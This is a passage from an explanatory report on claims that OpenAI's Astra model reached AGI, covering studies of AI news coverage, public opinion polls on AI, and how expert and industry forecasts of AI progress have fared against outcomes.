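Critics also noticed that OpenAI's advance draft for reporters had given the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% instead of 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's table, 98.6% was the score at maximum effort, while OpenAI's published figures are the best at any effort. Forlini found that OpenAI had also altered five figures after publication, according to The Next Web, and these changes are harder to explain. The reported rate of made-up answers by Astra on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers suspected OpenAI of repeating tests until the numbers improved. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought that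 scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what they changed.

With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and admitted that it had been wrong. It called Astra a step change, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike much of human life, the games have fixed rules and a definite goal.

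### Whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition

Under the Charter, a system is AGI if it can do most economically valuable work better than people, largely on its own. Business Standard divided this into two requirements, autonomy and breadth of work, and judged Astra closer to autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model.

The argument that Astra is AGI starts with its ability to use a computer. Companies had mostly relied on programmers to connect an AI system to each piece of software separately. A model that works from the screen, like a person, can in principle use any program that an office worker can. Forlini pointed out that Anthropic had offered a trial version of this in 2024, but Brockman thought Astra was the first to do it well enough to be extremely useful. OpenAI showed it formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.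 On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. Astra could also do mathematics far beyond the ability of most professionals. If economically valuable work mostly means work at a computer, a single system that can attempt nearly all of it looks a lot like what the Charter describes.

Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks. On AutomationBench, which has models complete workflows with many steps, it scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%. These scores alone don't show whether Astra does the work better than a person, because a human worker might also fail many of the tasks. But they do count against Astra on the standard Brockman had set in the spring, under which AGI would do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

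OpenAI had a more suitable test, GDPval, in which professionals compare AI's work with that of experienced people in the same occupation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the company left GDPval out of the launch materials. The omission left Brockman without the most relevant evidence for his claim, though it proves nothing about the result.

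Outside testers found mixed results. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol. Astra improved on long office projects but fell behind Sol on customer support, scientific programming, and the firm's version of GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. The lower GDPval result makes it harder to argue that Astra was the model that reached AGI, although it doesn't show that Astra is worse than people, because the firm's version ranks AI models against one another.

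Whether Astra meets the Charter's requirement of autonomy is also less clear than the demonstrations suggest. OpenAI designed Astra to wait for a person's approval on consequential decisions, and its safety checks can pause the model during a task. A company may have good reasons to limit a system that could do more. Whether such a system is "highly autonomous" depends on whether the Charter's phrase refers to what the system can do or to what its makers allow it to do.

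Some experts rejected the claim on other grounds. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would rule out AGI if it had to match people at everything, but the Charter's definition covers only most economically valuable work, and few employers pay for what an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised the Charter itself, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, since no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good reason to withhold the label and to avoid declaring that Astra falls short.

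Judged by the Charter's definition, Brockman's claim was only partly supported. He had fairly good evidence that Astra could work on its own across many kinds of software, but little evidence that it outperformed people at most paid work. His claim went further than OpenAI's published results, so it was hype when he made it, even if people later date AGI from about that time.

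## What studies of news coverage and opinion polls show

Only some of the headlines about Brockman's remarks were careful, but a few headlines can't show how the press usually covers AI. Researchers study that through content analysis, in which they gather the articles that meet a fixed rule and record the same features of each one, such as whom the reporter quotes. Bareis's study of chatbot hype did not include counts of such features.

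### What researchers have counted in the news

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, written for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

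That press release also says that a third of the articles were based on industry sources, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the figure as a third of the unique sources. Because reporters often quote several people in one article, companies could supply a third of the sources and still appear in most of the articles. Either way, they supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities did.

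Reporters rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem. The same team wrote elsewhere that British coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve nearly any problem. Separate articles that presented AI as the answer to cancer, renewable energy and coffee delivery could give readers the impression that one machine could do everything, even if no reporter claimed it.

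Professors quoted in the news are not always independent of industry. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) found in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* that ten scholars received over 70% of the news mentions in the study, and that many of the ten had ties to industry.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) reached a more favourable view of the press. They studied 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT's launch. Three graduate students recorded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its costs, whom it quoted, and whether it used extravagant or disappointed language. The table leaves out articles in which neither benefits nor costs dominated.

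| Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post (48) | 50% | 29% |
| The New York Times (60) | 43% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal (100) | 27% | 58% |
| Quoting only people invested in the AI product (52) | 21% | 71% |
| Quoting other people as well (115) | 32% | 46% |
| Quoting nobody invested in the product (41) | 71% | 12% |

Benefits dominated in 46% of all articles and costs in 37%, but nearly half the sample came from The Wall Street Journal. In the other two newspapers combined, costs dominated in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%.

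Tone seems to vary more with the sources than with the newspaper. The table can't show that the sources caused the tone, because a reporter writing about a new product will naturally call the company that makes it, while one investigating biased software will call its critics. The "invested" category also included university researchers talking about systems they were building.

Few articles contained extravagant language, and in those that did, it was often limited to a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry. Disappointment was more common, as in a New York Times article about the faded ambitions of IBM's Watson. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and reporters who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

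Cautious coverage can be inaccurate, and Vicsek and colleagues did not check whether the articles were right. On 29 June 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers thought it was time to reset expectations of AI. The researchers may well have been right that companies were exaggerating what their products could do, but a reader who relied on the article to predict the next few years would have been badly misled. Vicsek and colleagues point out that constant attention to AI's present limits can suggest that the future will be much the same.

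The third study covers a longer period, from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage showed fascination with ChatGPT, but it also compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change and described struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. All three papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain, which the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability".

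Magalhães doesn't think this excuses the journalists. He argues that by presenting AI as inevitable they served the interests of large technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Whether opponents deserve more space is partly a question of values, so counting articles can't settle it. His complaint is also different from the complaint about hype, since a newspaper could overstate how inevitable AI is while describing its abilities accurately.

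### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies cover different periods. In the three American dailies, the number of articles about AI rose from 2016 to a peak in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023. The British study covers the rise and the American one covers the decline, when companies had less to announce and reporters had time to ask what had become of earlier promises. Magalhães and Smit's study covers both the decline and the excitement over ChatGPT.

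The outlets differ as well. Both later studies used prestigious newspapers, which may be more critical than the rest of the press. The gap between The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post shows how much the choice of one newspaper can change a result.

Most of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers measured different things. Brennen and Nielsen recorded what prompted each article and who supplied the information, whereas Vicsek and colleagues concentrated on tone. An article can start from a company's announcement and still criticise the product. American reporters also relied heavily on industry, quoting someone from a company in 155 of the 208 articles (about three-quarters), even though they seldom repeated the industry's grandest language.

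None of these researchers measured hype in the sense of claims stronger than the evidence for them. Vicsek and colleagues define hype as extravagant language combined with a rise in coverage. Their definition can therefore include extravagant sentences that are true, and it leaves out calm reports of misleading test scores. Many of the errors in the announcements about GPT-4's bar exam and Astra's game scores were stated calmly, and someone classifying the text would need to know the research to notice them.

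Larger samples bring other problems, such as differences in tone between regions. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. The share of articles with a moral about caution was 15 percentage points higher in North America than in the other regions. But North American news was more negative in general. The models rated 33% of its AI articles as negative, compared with 41% of its articles on other subjects. When Piper and Pearman allowed for negative tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points.

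The researchers conclude that the caution comes largely from a regional habit of negative reporting. That is plausible, but they used the same models to rate both the tone and the moral of each article, and an article that warns about AI will nearly always sound negative. Adjusting for tone may therefore remove some real concern about AI along with the general negativity. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence against the idea that North American reporters were unusually hostile to AI.

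*AI hype through an African lens* (2026) examined 724 online articles from 26 African countries and found that Western authors dominated the coverage, which focused mostly on technical and economic questions.

### Why newsrooms take part

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, reporters described the pressure to keep up. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic described a "swarming effect", in which journalists feel the whole world is discussing a subject because people in their social media feeds are. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, said coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. By the time anyone can answer those questions, newsrooms have moved on to the next release.

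News organisations also have their own interests in hype. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) identifies five functions of hype. It draws attention to people who seem to understand the new technology, guides spending, lets a newsroom look modern, leads to partnerships or resistance, and makes journalists reconsider what their job is.

Two researchers who followed a local news project at the Associated Press found that staff could justify their plans and get resources more easily by calling them AI projects. The label also affects whom reporters quote. Reporters relied on government officials and administrators in earlier coverage of automation, but turned to technology executives once "AI" became the usual term, according to *AI hype in journalism*, a summary of an editorial on the research.

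Some publishers now have a financial relationship with the companies they cover. The Wall Street Journal and Axios have both made agreements with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's coverage was favourable, but the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied appeared before its agreement, so the newspaper's interest in business is a more likely explanation. Chinese journalists told another researcher that they worried about their independence, and sought approval before reporting critically on potential AI partners.

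Hype can also produce resistance. Media unions have negotiated limits on the use of AI, and the BBC published the errors it found when chatbots summarised its news.

The editorial by Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) in *AI Hype in Journalism* treats hype as a system built into journalism's routines and the industry's rhetoric. This helps explain why careful individual reporters don't change the overall pattern. Its weakness is that it shifts attention from whether a claim is justified to what effects it has. Lewis and colleagues go further and write that journalists sustain hype by repeatedly failing to cover AI critically, whether or not their coverage is favourable. By that standard, a reporter who accurately described a real advance could still be contributing to hype.

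### When people expect human-level AI

Many polls of the public cover AI, but very few include a question about when AGI will arrive. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) describes a Swedish survey with a similar question: whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could "perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Most respondents did not expect this ever to happen, and 12% expected it within ten years.

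AI researchers expected something similar much sooner. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate was an even chance of human-level AI by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), though their answers also changed substantially with the wording. The Swedish question sets a high bar, because someone who believes AI will soon do all office work but no robot will ever be a good nurse should answer "never". That person would agree with Brockman's spring 2026 description of AGI, which covered only tasks people do on a computer.

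*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how likely the American public and AI researchers thought it was that AI would have experiences of its own by 2034. The median member of the public gave this a 30% chance, and the median researcher 25%. These figures aren't forecasts of AGI, because a machine could be generally intelligent without having experiences.

### Speed, worry and general feeling

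Pollsters more often ask about the pace of AI. In October 2026, 64% of American adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, that AI was developing "too fast", while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported almost the same share, 63%, in February. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. This option seems to have drawn people away from the other two answers, since only 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly".

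"Too fast" is a judgement about what is desirable, so a person can think that AI is advancing slowly but still too fast for the law to keep up. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better measure of surprise. In the March poll, a slight majority said that the pace was faster than they had expected, which suggests that the many announcements since 2022 had not led most people to expect too much.

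How worried people say they are about AI depends heavily on the wording of the question, especially when the subject is extinction. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) includes a question Quinnipiac asked in September. The other figures below come from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*; an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*; and a poll of 3,008 registered voters in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

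| Poll in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, March | Somewhat or very concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Argument, May to June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

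These answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned, but wouldn't call it likely. YouGov also asked whether a technology *will* end humanity, not whether AI *could* threaten it, and did so before the public warnings of September. Sound polls could therefore support a headline that Americans were terrified or one that they were fairly calm.

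Jain's headline claims more than The Argument's poll shows. In the poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters could name only two, so someone who chose the cost of living and health care may still care about AI.

Polls also ask how people feel about AI in general. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. In the ABC poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good. The positive share is more than four times as large as Pew's, probably in large part because almost everyone in the ABC poll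 picked a side. Roser compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive answers in every one.

The same people can feel differently about AI's effect on their own lives. In the ABC poll, 50% said that AI was good for them personally and 49% that it was bad. In Ipsos polling, 63% of American adults agreed with the statement that products and services using AI make them nervous, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*. This figure may be somewhat high because survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are offered.

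*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more afraid of what it would do. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

None of these feelings shows whether people believe AGI is near. Jensen Huang is delighted and thinks AGI has already arrived, while many who signed the open letter of March 2023 feared it because they thought it might come soon. Someone who dislikes AI because it fills the internet with rubbish may not expect AGI at all.

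### Whether announcements change minds

Americans' attention to AI and concern about it have both grown since ChatGPT's launch. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2026). The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch.

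That timing fits the idea that news changed people's minds, but people also began to use chatbots themselves in those years, and some saw AI affect their work or their children's homework. Opinions can also affect the news people see, because worried people may read more about AI and editors publish what their readers want. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites European surveys in which differences in media coverage correlate with differences in opinion. Such surveys can't distinguish between these explanations either.

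Later trends depend on the question asked. Pew's measure of concern rose only from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026. Over roughly the same year, the share of Americans who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Opinion on Gallup's measure had improved over the previous two years, although company leaders were making large claims throughout. As early as August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of voters in a poll of 1,001 wanted slower AI development.

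September 2026 looks more promising as a natural experiment because so much happened at once. OpenAI launched Astra on the 3rd with talk of an AGI era, a proof about fluids followed on the 8th, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from the 18th to the 21st. The rise in concern may well have been a response to the news, but with so many events in one month, the polls can't show whether people reacted to boasts, warnings or what the models had actually done. They also measured worry rather than when people expected AGI.

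A proper experiment would randomly assign people to read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes something close, in which AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after reading a short text about AI risk. Their beliefs did not change significantly. The experts had a master's-level understanding of machine learning or had worked in it for at least a year, so most had probably heard the arguments before. Members of the public might be easier to persuade, though one article might not be enough.

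Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for AGI announcements, though it would not be hard to do. Researchers could show some people Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" and others a plain account of what Astra can do, then ask both groups when they expect AGI, once immediately and again a month later. Until someone does this, the claim that announcements make the public expect AGI sooner remains a reasonable guess.

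Announcements might also change what people think everyone else believes. In the survey on machine experience, members of the public guessed that the typical researcher would put the chance of machine experience by 2034 at about 50%, twice researchers' actual estimate. Both the public and researchers also overestimated the public's answer. The form of the question may explain part of this. When the survey asked for a year instead of a percentage, the median guess was still no later than the actual answer, but some very late guesses made the average much later.

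## How forecasts of AGI and AI progress have turned out

Researchers, company leaders and sceptics have made many forecasts about AI since ChatGPT's launch, and the dates for enough of them have passed to check who was right. A forecast of a test score or a company's revenue is easy to check because someone publishes the number. A forecast such as "AGI by 2028" is much harder to check unless the forecaster has said what would count as AGI.

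Forecasters who give probabilities can be compared more precisely. A common method is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). It happened in September 2026, so the optimists score 0.04 and the pessimists 0.49. One question can't show which group forecasts better in general, but it does show how much the experts disagreed.

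### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", meaning when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50%. The first two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The dates in the last row come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey.

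| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, the forecast year for AI being able to do every task was 2061. It moved one year earlier over the next six years, then 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The two columns of dates should be almost the same, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. They suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or may answer as if the question were about adoption.

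Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the researchers for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The 50% date was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three estimates, giving the probability that machines will have reached the milestone by year t, and then average the curves of all n people:

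F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t)

The published date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. It can be very sensitive to shifts in opinion when researchers are divided. If 60% of researchers were certain of 2030 and the rest were certain of 2100, the published date would be 2030, but it would be 2100 if only 40% were certain of 2030. Real opinions are spread out more evenly, so the effect is milder, but a 13-year jump in the published date doesn't necessarily mean that the typical researcher's forecast moved by 13 years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve-fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

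Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. Forecasts for 11 of them moved later, and the average forecast moved only one year earlier. ChatGPT seems to have affected researchers' general expectations for AI more than their forecasts for particular skills.

Experts' record of forecasting particular tasks is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reviewed the milestones in the 2016 survey and found that, in the broadest terms, the experts had got the speed of progress "just right". They did far worse on mathematics, where their forecasts for solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, were wrong by more than a quarter of a century. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 27 years. In the December 2024 survey, the 50% date was about 2054, according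 to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Portfolio also reports that AI Impacts got replies from only 10% of the researchers it contacted for the latest survey. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so the 2042 forecast is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

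### An answer about method, quoted as one about dates

The survey that the AI Now Institute cites had more influence on the public argument, although it did not give a date for AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published it in March 2025 in a report on the future of the field. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may not refer to all 475.

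The survey question was about whether current approaches would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported the result correctly, though its headline narrowed "current approaches" to language models. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* turned the result into a verdict on the industry's spending. Fortune (2025) set it against predictions about timing. Altman had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Amodei had said the milestone "could come as early as 2026". The article then presented the survey as support for the sceptics. A reader would naturally have concluded that three-quarters of researchers thought AGI was far away.

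But someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI soon if they think researchers will find what is missing. Sutskever had expressed much the same two beliefs in his Vancouver talk three months earlier.

In a small poll from October 2026, some researchers said both that AGI already existed or was near and that it would need a fundamental breakthrough. The publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about date and method separately, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. These groups total 68 people, and 54 of the 103 said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 people must have given both answers (68 + 54 − 103). The sample is too small to represent the field, and some of the answers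 look inconsistent, since a person who thinks AGI exists should not also think it needs a breakthrough. Still, the AAAI result can't be used to infer a date for AGI.

The AAAI result also reflects the views of university researchers more than those of researchers at the companies building the models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive progress than the people at AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models but also have a financial interest in believing in them, so neither group is obviously more trustworthy.

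It isn't possible to say whether the 76% were right, because companies have changed the methods of March 2025 while scaling them up, and people still disagree about whether the result is AGI.

### Dated claims by company leaders and sceptics

The deadlines for some predictions have passed. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against him. Musk was wrong. By then, models were better than most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new memories on the ten-ability test.

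In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in "3 to 6 months" (*2025 in AI predictions*). *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, marks this one as missed. The forecast is easier to check than most, but it doesn't specify whose code he meant. An AI company whose engineers use its tools all day would reach 90% long before banks and government offices.

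The website also marks Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. That verdict is more debatable, because people can reasonably disagree about when software has joined a workforce. By early September 2026, the site had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

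The site's success rate of one in five may make forecasters look less accurate than they were. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than the average one, and gives no credit for being close. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's claim that it was "likely (p=.6)" that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a different OpenAI model solved one about nine months after his deadline. His prediction was much closer than that of the conference researchers who expected it around 2054.

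Sceptics' forecasts have also had mixed results. Marcus predicted that no system would solve more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* rates his forecast as correct, and says AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension. The forecast was specific enough to check, but fairly safe given how hard most of the tasks are.

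Marcus's forecasting was less accurate on mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's advances in the subject. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Many people who said in 2024 and 2025 that AI was hitting a wall were wrong in substance, but their claims can't be scored strictly because they gave neither a measure nor a date. Altman's statement that AGI was coming into view can't be scored strictly for the same reason.

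More careful forecasts of AI's limits have also failed before their deadlines. *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would be unable to do by the end of the year. One was that AI, without special training or much help from the software around the model, would be unable to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

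### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Picking out individual hits and misses can make almost anyone look foolish, so Todd tried to be more systematic. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he reviewed the previous 18 months and compared the forecasts of five groups: AI experts, the public, company leaders, himself, and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

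Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He says anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

These are some of the forecasts he checked:

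| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
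| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The hours in the third row are the time a human expert would need for the task, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

Todd's worst misses were in mathematics. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they came close to that more than three years early. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. AI has already done so, which gives his forecast a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

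He gives two other reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A score that doubles at regular intervals takes four doublings to get from 2% to 32%, but only one more to reach 64%. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will guess too low. Growth has to slow as the score nears 100%, but most of the rise happens very quickly.

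Todd expected the leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, but he now thinks this may be too high. He and most other forecasters also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. They have been right so far, since AI has had no large effect on total output or employment.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was one of the most accurate forecasts, although many people thought it extreme. It described AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence, all during 2027. In February, two of its authors calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38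 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### What the scores leave out

Todd's conclusion depends partly on which forecasts he counted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose participants did much better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Where they missed, they also tended to expect too little progress. They forecast 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

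By the spring of 2026, superforecasters, who did worst in Todd's review, had come to expect faster AI progress than experts did. They expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The measures also overlap. The same improvements in reasoning raise a model's scores on mathematics, programming and long software tasks, so a forecaster who underestimated those improvements would have guessed too low on all of them. Five such errors are weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress than five unrelated errors would be.

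Todd's rule of thumb about company leaders comes from short forecasts, and nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to longer ones. If it does, AGI "in two years" would mean AGI in two to six years. His title is also slightly misleading, because he shows that the leaders' claims came close to the truth, but not that the leaders had good public evidence when they made them.

None of the rows in Todd's table measures AGI, which is the table's most important limit. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes AI look better than it is at messy everyday work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's results would suggest. Naam admits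 that he has little data from Anthropic, which has published less. His argument is consistent with Todd's finding that AI did better on the tests than people had expected, but it means that a forecaster could be right about every test and still be wrong about AGI under a definition based on work, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that those who predicted a transformed world have not been right so far. He finds this puzzling given how much AI has improved, and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

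### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

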